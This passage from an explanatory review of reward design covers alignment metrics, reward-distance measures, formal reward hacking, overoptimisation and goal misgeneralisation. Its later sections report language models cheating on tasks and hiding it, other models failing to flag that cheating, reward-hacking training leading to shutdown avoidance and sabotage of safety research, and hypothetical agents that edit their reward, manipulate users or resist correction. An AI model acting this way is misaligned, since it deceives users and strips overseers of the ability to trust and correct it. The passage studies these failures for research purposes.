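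P20, for example, discarded [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, and submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. Multiplying the discarded function by 100 and adding 5 gives [−5, 15, −5, 105], which is almost the submitted one. Neither operation changes the best policy when every episode has the same length. The two functions therefore specify nearly the same task, but a neural network that works with rewards of around 1 may fail when they are around 100.

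The figure of 15 in 22 is weaker evidence than the computer experiments. The threshold of 20,000 is only four steps per episode, and the researchers had nine chances to find a better function for someone who had tried four. The test also ignored the algorithm each person had chosen. An expert who picked a bad reward would count as having overfit, even if that reward worked no better with their own algorithm.

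Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one domain, in which everyone agrees on the measure of fitness. Their definition also doesn't account for the order in which people try things, although someone who has just tested a reward with one algorithm will probably test it with that algorithm again. The 30 experts had only an hour to design a reward, and 24 of them were doctoral students or undergraduates. Still, they had only four numbers to set, and a real robot's reward would usually be harder to get right.

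### Ranking recorded behaviour

Computing a best policy is impossible in most realistic tasks, and training an agent for every candidate reward is slow. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a cheaper test that involves no training. A person compares recorded trajectories, each a sequence of states and actions, and says which they prefer. The reward function and discount factor also rank the trajectories, by their returns. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

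TAC = (P − Q) / √[ (P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀) ]

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is again Kendall's correlation.

Suppose a person watches four lives in Hungry-Thirsty and ranks them A, B, C, D by the number of meals. In life D the agent stood at the water and never ate. A reward function that favours being free of thirst gives them returns of 50, 50, 10 and 20. Of the six pairs, four agree, C and D are the wrong way round, and A and B are tied only under the reward. The coefficient is

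(4 − 1) / √(6 × 5) = 3/√30 ≈ 0.55

The items can also be gambles. In one of Muslimani and colleagues' examples, a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. Driving with a 10 per cent chance of crashing has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, whereas a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The reward would match the person's ranking only if a crash had a return below −90. Both rankings put the safe drive first, so comparing only the best behaviour would not reveal the disagreement.

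The coefficient doesn't change if the designer multiplies the reward by a positive number. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it either, if the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. The proof assumes infinite trajectories. If a recording stops after 200 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, about 13 per cent of the last state's potential remains in the return and could change a close ranking.

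Muslimani and colleagues found that coefficients from 12 trajectories in Hungry-Thirsty correlated highly with those from 1,200. They then asked 11 practitioners to choose repeatedly between two reward functions, given a ranking of 12 trajectories that was described as an expert's but was actually based on fitness. When the practitioners saw only the reward functions, they chose the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time. This rose to 93 per cent when they also saw the coefficient, and was 95 per cent with a diagram of the two rankings. The practitioners also found the task less demanding with this added information.

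Someone who sees two coefficients can pick the reward with the higher one, so the improvement mainly shows that the coefficient predicted which reward would train better agents in a small number of pairs. The researchers had picked those pairs partly because they were easy to misjudge.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. Eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft, and six of them saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The difference was only just statistically significant, and the groups were tiny. The reported mean and standard error for the five imply that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never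 did.

Even with the coefficient, people adjusted their reward weights an average of 44 times, so Muslimani and colleagues also used the coefficient to train reward models directly. It changes only when two trajectories swap places in the ranking, so it has no useful gradient. They replaced each comparison with a smooth function of the difference in returns, tanh(αΔ), where Δ is positive if the model agrees with the person. The resulting loss, Soft-TAC, nearly ignores pairs that the model gets badly wrong, whereas the usual loss, cross-entropy, is steepest on them. If α is 1 and the model ranks a pair the wrong way by a difference of 3, the slope is 0.01 for Soft-TAC and 0.95 for cross-entropy. This makes Soft-TAC less sensitive to a person's mistakes but slower to correct large errors in the model.

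Results were mixed. In Lunar Lander, Soft-TAC led to a 70 per cent success rate and cross-entropy to 50 per cent, but the difference was not significant. The two scored nearly the same on Hopper, a one-legged robot, at about 1,011 and 991, while agents trained on the environment's own reward scored 2,540. Soft-TAC was clearly better in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where its average best lap was 270.7 seconds, compared with 277.7 for cross-entropy and 276.0 for the default reward. The labels for the racing game came from lap times, so no person had to judge the driving.

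*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) examines using the coefficient to discard bad rewards before training on them. The paper reports that the coefficient reliably predicted which trained agents people would prefer only when the set of preferences was large enough. Its main experiments collected at most 40 preferences, probably too few for the coefficient to help.

### Distances between reward functions

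If designers can write down the true reward, as in a benchmark, they can compare a learned reward with it directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* why this can be better than training an agent and watching it. The agent may behave badly because it failed to learn, even if the reward is good, and the test may not expose the errors in a bad reward. Suppose the user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C instead of B.

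Subtracting one function from the other doesn't give a sensible distance, because doubling every reward would create a large difference without changing any behaviour. Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC, first removes the effect of potential-based shaping:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from every reward for leaving s, so subtracting the average reward for leaving s cancels Φ(s). The other terms cancel Φ(s′) and any constant.

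To see it work, take two states, X and Y, with potentials of 0 and 10, a discount factor of 0.9 and no reward except shaping. Going from X to Y earns 9, going back earns −10, staying in X earns 0 and staying in Y earns −1. The average reward for leaving X (counting staying as leaving and returning) is 4.5, for Y it is −5.5, and overall it is −0.5. For the move from X to Y the formula gives

9 + 0.9 × (−5.5) − 4.5 − 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0

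The other three moves also come to 0, so nothing remains of a reward that consisted only of shaping.

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two cleaned-up functions over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent functions and 1 for exact opposites. Positive scaling and constant shifts do not change the correlation, so they, like shaping, do not affect the distance.

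A small distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by following the best policy for the other function. The loss is at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

where D is the distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true rewards, and K is how many times more often the best policies make any transition than the chosen set does. The guarantee holds even in environments where the transitions work differently, but it is very loose. For the forager on nine squares, covering all combinations of square, action and next square equally makes K 324. With a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier 16K/(1 − γ) is 51,840, so the distance would have to be minute before the bound ruled anything out. In practice, people use EPIC to rank rewards.

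In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) identified another change that affects the EPIC distance but not the ranking of policies. If an action can lead to several next states, only the average reward over them affects how good a policy is, so a designer can move reward from one outcome to another as long as the average stays the same. The function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] does this in Hungry-Thirsty because it rewards a meal only when thirst doesn't return at the same time. If all four combinations of hunger and thirst are equally common in the chosen set, its correlation with the fitness-based reward is 0.58. The EPIC distance is therefore 0.46, although the two functions rank all policies identically.

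STARC metrics are a family of distances that remove this difference too. One version picks any fixed policy, computes its value function V, and replaces each reward with the average of R − V(s) + γV(s′) over the possible next states. It then divides each function by its overall size and measures the distance between the results. The distance is 0 exactly when two functions rank all policies the same way, so [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] is at distance 0 from fitness.

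Skalse and colleagues also prove a stronger guarantee. When an agent switches to a policy that the proxy reward ranks at least as high, the true return it loses is at most a constant times the STARC distance, measured as a share of the gap in true return between the best and worst possible policies. This bound applies to partly trained agents as well as optimal ones. There is also a lower bound on the worst such loss, so a large distance means that some switch of this kind would greatly reduce the true return. EPIC has no such lower bound, and its upper bound depends on the size of the rewards, which can be large even where all policies earn nearly the same return.

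STARC achieves this by computing the distance for one specific environment. Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no distance measure can guarantee that a large distance leads to worse policies in every environment, because all policies are equally good when actions have no effect. STARC therefore suits a designer who knows where the reward will be used, while EPIC is better when the environment is unknown.

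In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states, the correlation between distance and lost reward was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable STARC metric. In larger environments, the distance must be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be far off. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the real distance was 0. Their estimate for the reward's exact opposite was 1.71, so the two rewards were still ranked correctly. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with cases where few transitions are available.

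None of these guarantees covers how easily an agent can learn from a reward. Using a reward at distance 0 from fitness didn't help the Q-learners with a discount factor of 0.99. The distances also penalise useful departures from fitness. Singh and colleagues' best reward for the planner that kept checking an empty square would be far from fitness by either measure, yet it led to many more meals than rewarding fitness did.

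*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) explicitly states which of the two questions it addresses. It evaluates learned rewards with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient and trains no policies, because training would take too many resources and because it aims to produce rewards that agree with the true reward, whether or not they are good to train on.

### Trajectories that nobody sampled

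Tests based on recorded behaviour cover only what the recorded agents did. Suppose the designer has five recordings of the forager whose critic gives 0.3 for entering the square beside the food. In four of them, the forager passes through that square once and then eats, after 4, 6, 8 or 10 moves. In the fifth, it never gets near the food. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are 0.97, 0.79, 0.64, 0.52 and 0. A person who prefers quicker meals would rank the recordings in the same order, so the coefficient is a perfect 1.

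A better optimiser would discover that it can step in and out of the square forever, for a return of 1.28 and no meals. If the designer had included that trajectory, it would have been in the wrong order with all four successful ones and tied with the fifth in the person's ranking. The coefficient would have been

(10 − 4) / √(14 × 15) ≈ 0.41

More recordings of the same agents wouldn't have revealed the problem. Muslimani and colleagues' finding that 12 trajectories do nearly as well as 1,200 has the same limitation, because the 12 came from the 1,200. They advise collecting varied behaviour, and took their own trajectories from agents partly trained on different rewards. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports coefficients of 0.60 to 0.72 for its own method on three simulated robots, using trajectories from training. Those figures are weak evidence of what a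 more capable agent would do with the same rewards.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward to demonstrate the problem. In their maze, an agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. The Mirage reward equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. They measured its EPIC distance from the true reward using transitions from an agent that moved at random, from an expert, and from a mixture of both:

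| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | −5.2 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks better than the reward learned from preferences when judged on random or expert behaviour, but an agent trained on Mirage does terribly. The random agent rarely reaches the spot, and the expert has no reason to go there. A mixture of the two behaviours gets around the wall and then strays, so it reaches the spot often enough to expose the difference.

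Testing a reward on every conceivable transition also has a drawback. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC already evaluates learned rewards on transitions outside their training data, where their values are unreliable. A reward model may then score poorly because of transitions that could never happen.

Even a trajectory that is in the sample may hardly affect the coefficient. An optimiser looks for the highest-ranked trajectories, whereas the coefficient takes account of all of them, which *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* counts as an advantage. Suppose a reward ranks 1,000 trajectories correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. Only 999 of the 499,500 pairs are in the wrong order, so the coefficient is 0.996, but an agent that maximises this reward will choose the worst trajectory.

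A designer can look for such cases by training an agent on the candidate reward, adding its trajectories to the sample and asking the person to rank the sample again. This requires the training that the coefficient was meant to avoid, and it finds only the mistakes that this agent is strong enough to exploit.

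## How learners and searches exploit errors in reward and fitness

Errors in a fitness function or a reward can stay hidden until a search or an agent exploits them. Even when the fitness function and reward are correct, the agent can learn a different goal that happened to match them in training.

### Searches that exploit the fitness score

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures, made of connected blocks, to move across land. A creature's fitness was its average horizontal speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and fell over instead of walking. When a ten-metre tower topples, its centre of gravity moves five metres sideways, which over ten seconds averages half a metre per second. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

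Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, include this case among 32 accounts from researchers who evolve programs and simulated organisms. They think the most common surprise in the field is that a score selects for something its designer didn't intend.

Fixing a fitness measure can also introduce a new error to exploit. Peter Krcah bred similar creatures to jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into motionless towers. He then scored them by the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest. This produced creatures with a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. Some scored nearly ten times as high as before without jumping. Neither score measured whether every part of the body was off the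 ground at once, as it is in a real jump.

Sometimes the score is reasonable but the simulator is faulty. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. With long steps, a falling cell could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed the cell out again, which gave the robot extra energy. The robots evolved to have very few cells and moved by vibrating across the ground. To prevent this, Cheney and colleagues increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

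Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations, and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. After every mutation, his system measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates in the main environment held steady for a while and then rose. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

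Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. Certain tasks sped up replication, and the organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each family line and eliminating any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

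Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions, so we can't tell from the collection how often searches exploit errors in their scores. The collection probably also favours blatant exploits, because researchers are likely to inspect a creature that scores ten times too high but might mistake a 5 per cent gain from a simulator error for good design.

### When a proxy can be hacked

An agent can exploit its reward in the same way, and a learned reward is hard to check because nobody wrote down its rules. In one case, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed itself between the object and the camera, and the learned reward model wrongly gave it a high reward.

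Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare a true reward, which has the role of fitness here, with a proxy that the agent learns from. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's expected return. Switching from π to π′ then looks like an improvement but makes things worse. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable.

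Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room is truly worth 1, but the designer may leave some of them out of the proxy:

| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy for attic only | Proxy for attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The proxy for attic and bedroom is safe, because any improvement in it adds at least 1 to the true reward and neglecting the kitchen subtracts at most 1, so the true reward never falls.

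A proxy can also safely ignore differences in value, within limits. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each. The proxy never ranks a worse choice above a better one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

Even the safe proxy in the table fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, while another cleans it with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (0.6 against 0.5) but has a lower true return (0.6 against 1.5).

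Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can use any stochastic policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same return. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that depend on how often the policy takes each action in each state. Small changes to the policy can shift these weights in many directions. Unless both rewards rank these changes the same way, some small change raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem.

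Potential-based shaping passes this test because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Most other simplifications fail. When the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, however, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, as long as the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which restates and corrects the theorem for this case, also extends the theory to agents that exploit errors in a learned model of the world. It finds a similar impossibility result there, but no matching guarantee for finite lists.

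The definition is so strict that one pair of policies ranked in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the agent is to find it. In 2022, Pan and colleagues trained agents on hand-made proxies in several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. Skalse and colleagues suggest treating learned rewards as aids to learning rather than as specifications to optimise, which is close to Sorg's separation of the reward that guides an agent from the one used to evaluate it.

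### Why more optimisation can lower true fitness

In many experiments, the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. This happened to language models trained to agree with their own majority vote when they began giving the same answer to every question.

Suppose a robot has eight hours to clean, and t hours of work on a room are worth √t, since the first hour removes the most dirt. The owner cares equally about the attic and the kitchen, but the proxy reward counts only the attic. The robot starts by spending one hour in each room and six hours idle.

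| Attic hours | Kitchen hours | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 7 | 1 | 2.65 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

While the robot has idle time, it can work more in the attic without working less in the kitchen. After that, it has to take any extra attic time from the kitchen. The last hour adds 0.18 to the proxy and subtracts 0.82 from the true value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020 that, under assumptions like these, a proxy that omits something important can lead to arbitrarily low true reward.

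Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, so that they could compute the "true" score of any text, and trained smaller proxies on its judgements. When they sampled many responses and kept the one the proxy liked best, the true score's gain over the starting model followed

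d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's. The fitted number α describes how fast the score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5. When d reaches 10, the chosen responses are no better than the starting model's. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with a logarithm in the second term.

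The decline can also be abrupt. Skalse and colleagues cite an agent that learned to cartwheel in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and outperformed earlier agents by so much that it broke the simulator. A proxy can therefore seem safe with every learner tested so far and fail with a better one.

### Goals that matched only in training

An agent can also go wrong when its reward is correct. Suppose a forager gets a reward of 1 for each meal and trains in a world where the food is always in the top right corner. Heading for the food and heading for that corner bring the same reward, so training doesn't favour one over the other. If the food later moves, a forager that learned to head for the corner will still go there, even though the corner is now empty. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something that coincided with the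 reward only in training.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, agents often ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune tried to evolve networks that could learn which objects were food and which were poison. They randomised which objects were which in every generation so that networks could not inherit the answer. But they always presented food and poison alternately, and the best networks ignored most of their senses and alternated between eating and not eating.

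An agent that keeps learning can correct many such errors. With a learning rate of 0.5, three visits to the empty corner cut a Q-table entry from 1 to 0.125. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align such agents, stresses in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the correction can come too late. His examples are an agent copying itself to another computer or editing its own reward function. The agent would carry out such a plan because its learned value function gave the plan a high value, before the reward could correct that estimate.

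Similarly, a person may never try an addictive drug because they expect addiction to be bad, even though the drug would produce a strong reward signal. Some people with an addiction take medicine that blocks the drug's effect, which amounts to editing their own reward function. This is sensible for the person, but a designer who relied on the reward function to control an agent would lose that control if the agent did the same.

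### The analogy with human evolution

Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people use contraception and eat sweets that harm their health. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others warn that training an AI system on some measure may also fail to make it care about that measure, just as many generations of selection for reproduction produced creatures that want other things.

Quintin Pope disputes the comparison between evolution and AI training in *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, arguing that evolution shaped people's goals only indirectly, through a genome that builds reward circuits and a learning system. Each person then acquires goals by learning from those rewards. Ordinary training changes an AI system's parameters directly, so its closest counterpart is learning within a lifetime. On this view, people like ice cream because it contains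 sugar and fat, which their reward circuits respond to, and the lesson for a designer is simply not to reward the wrong things.

Pope's objection is weaker against methods that search for reward functions, because they have an outer loop like evolution's. In Hungry-Thirsty, an agent with the thirst penalty would still make trips to the water even if thirst no longer prevented eating, much as people still crave sugar when food is plentiful. Ackley and Littman's shielding is another way inherited rewards can drift from fitness. But evolution is only a loose guide to systems trained directly on their tasks, because it is a single case and no designer inspected the results and changed the rewards.

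Alex Turner's *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) challenges the related assumption that a trained agent will want reward for its own sake. In many algorithms, reward only strengthens whatever behaviour came before it. The two-button agent consisted of one number, θ, which rose when the left button gave more reward. Nothing in it represented reward, so it could not have tried to take control of the reward's source. A more capable agent might understand how its reward counter works and still not want to tamper with it.

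Turner's argument is a good reason not to assume that every agent will try to take over its own reward signal. It is less reassuring about what the agent will want instead, because reward that only strengthens behaviour can still strengthen the wrong behaviour. The bicycle agent didn't need to want reward to learn to ride in circles. The argument also applies poorly to planners such as Singh and colleagues', which explicitly compute the policy with the highest predicted reward.

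### Cheating by current language models

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR reported a time horizon of 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol if cheating counts as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR doesn't consider these figures robust. A developer who chose between models using time horizons that count cheating as success would be selecting partly for cheating.

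Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* also finds that AI systems quite often cheat on very difficult, long-running tasks and don't make this clear in their reports, even when the user would obviously want to know. Other AI systems that continue the work often fail to flag the cheating. This is one person's experience and gives no rate, but it suggests that using one model to check another's work is not a dependable safeguard.

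The cause of cheating isn't always clear from the behaviour. *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* gives two possible explanations for lying and cheating by o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Training may have rewarded some answers that o3 reached by cheating, which would be reward hacking. Or training may have had no such loopholes but made o3 more ruthless in pursuing results, which then led it to cheat in use. Closing loopholes in the training reward would help only in the first case.

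Two experiments from 2025 suggest that learning to exploit a reward can affect behaviour more widely. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues trained language models on examples of harmless exploits in small writing and coding tasks. The models then exploited scoring in new settings, for example by preferring less knowledgeable graders. GPT-4.1 also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as trying to avoid being shut down.

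MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to real training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about possible exploits, then trained it on real coding environments where those exploits worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere, including by trying to sabotage safety research. Further training on chat-like conversations made it behave well in conversation, but problems remained when it worked as an agent. Both studies made exploits unusually easy to learn, so their results don't show how often ordinary training has such effects.

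### Adapting the reward to user feedback

If designers can't write a safe reward in advance, they might let users correct it as the agent learns. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, sketch such a system for agents that learn mainly from their own experience. They want rewards to come from measured consequences, such as exam results or heart rate, because a person who judges an action before it is taken may not recognise a good new idea.

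In their proposal, a neural network computes the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's reports of how satisfied they are then adjust the network. If a step counter supplied a reward every minute and the user gave feedback once a week, each piece of feedback would guide about 10,000 rewards.

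Silver and Sutton describe this as bi-level optimisation and connect it to intrinsic reward, citing the 2004 paper by Chentanez, Barto and Singh. User feedback takes the place of fitness, and the network supplies the reward that the agent learns from. The design resembles BARFI, with the user's satisfaction as the primary reward. Silver and Sutton argue that it allows gradual correction, so if an agent told to make paperclips began to cause concern, the reward could change before the agent used up the world's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

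Byrnes thinks the proposal would fail with a sufficiently capable agent. Such an agent could raise the step count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. If the unhappy user's feedback then shifted weight from steps to sleep, the agent could drug the user instead. Choosing among combinations of signals doesn't help if every combination leads to bad behaviour when a powerful agent maximises it.

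User feedback is also a measurement, so an agent can manipulate it by deceiving users or pressuring them into reporting satisfaction. Developers usually fix a faulty agent by switching it off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work for a while, then fail once agents can anticipate the intervention and plan around it.

The best reply is that agents will be weak before they are powerful. A weak agent's attempts at manipulation would mostly fail and earn bad feedback, so it might learn to avoid manipulation before it became good at it. Byrnes answers that agents make exceptions to early lessons when they later learn that the exceptions work better. A chess program, for example, soon learns that losing its queen is bad, but a strong program still discovers when to sacrifice it.

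Whether an agent benefits from manipulating its user depends largely on whether the user notices. If the user catches the agent tampering with the step counter and can still change its reward, the feedback works as Silver and Sutton intend. Flattery is harder to correct because the user may enjoy it and give the agent good feedback. Silver and Sutton compare their system to the way people adjust the goals they set for one another when someone games them. That usually works because neither person can stop the other from objecting, but a much more capable agent might be able to stop its user. So far the dispute rests on arguments, and a test with today's agents would provide little evidence about agents able to resist correction.

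### What the remedies achieve

A designer can hold back part of the fitness test and use it only to check the results. This takes little extra work and has worked well where the main danger was training for too long, as in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments with majority votes. A held-out test can still fail if it differs recognisably from normal use, as Ofria's did. It also loses its value if the designer keeps choosing candidates by their scores on it, because it then becomes part of the fitness function.

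Using several fitness measures helps only if they fail in different ways. Combining Krcah's two scores for jumping would not have helped, since a tall creature with a heavy head does well on both. Lehman and colleagues also describe GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. It scored each program by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and it and all its competitors then received perfect scores. Adding more tests that relied on the same files would not have prevented this.

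In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining several reward models for language models worked better than using one, and worked best when the reward models had been separately trained from the start. Combining them did not eliminate reward hacking, because the reward models shared some errors.

Limiting optimisation mainly delays the exploitation of reward errors, as it did with the confidence and voting rewards. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't measurably improve the true score at a given distance. The penalty acted more like early stopping, though they caution that this result may depend on their settings. In their formula, the highest gain in true score is α²/(4β), so a better proxy that halved β would double it, whereas stopping at the best moment only reaches the existing proxy's peak.

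Designers can also correct the reward itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a repaired reward is unhackable relative to just two policies, the best policy for that reward and a trusted reference policy. If the best policy scores higher than the reference under the repaired reward, it is therefore no worse than the reference under the true reward. This is a useful check before deployment, but it doesn't cover the intermediate policies during training.

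Changing the environment can remove a specific exploit. Ellefsen and colleagues stopped their networks from alternating by presenting food and poison in random order. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failures by moving the coin in a small share of the training levels. Both changes worked because the researchers had found the accidental pattern and could break it.

Repairs are less reliable when a simulator has many unknown faults. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

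Developers may be able to limit the wider effects of cheating where some is likely to remain. MacDiarmid and colleagues changed the training instructions to say that exploiting the reward was acceptable. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but its misbehaviour in other settings fell by 75 to 90 per cent. They attribute this fall to the model no longer learning to associate cheating with being a bad actor in general. The training reward was as easy to exploit as before, so a developer who needed working code would still have to fix the tests.
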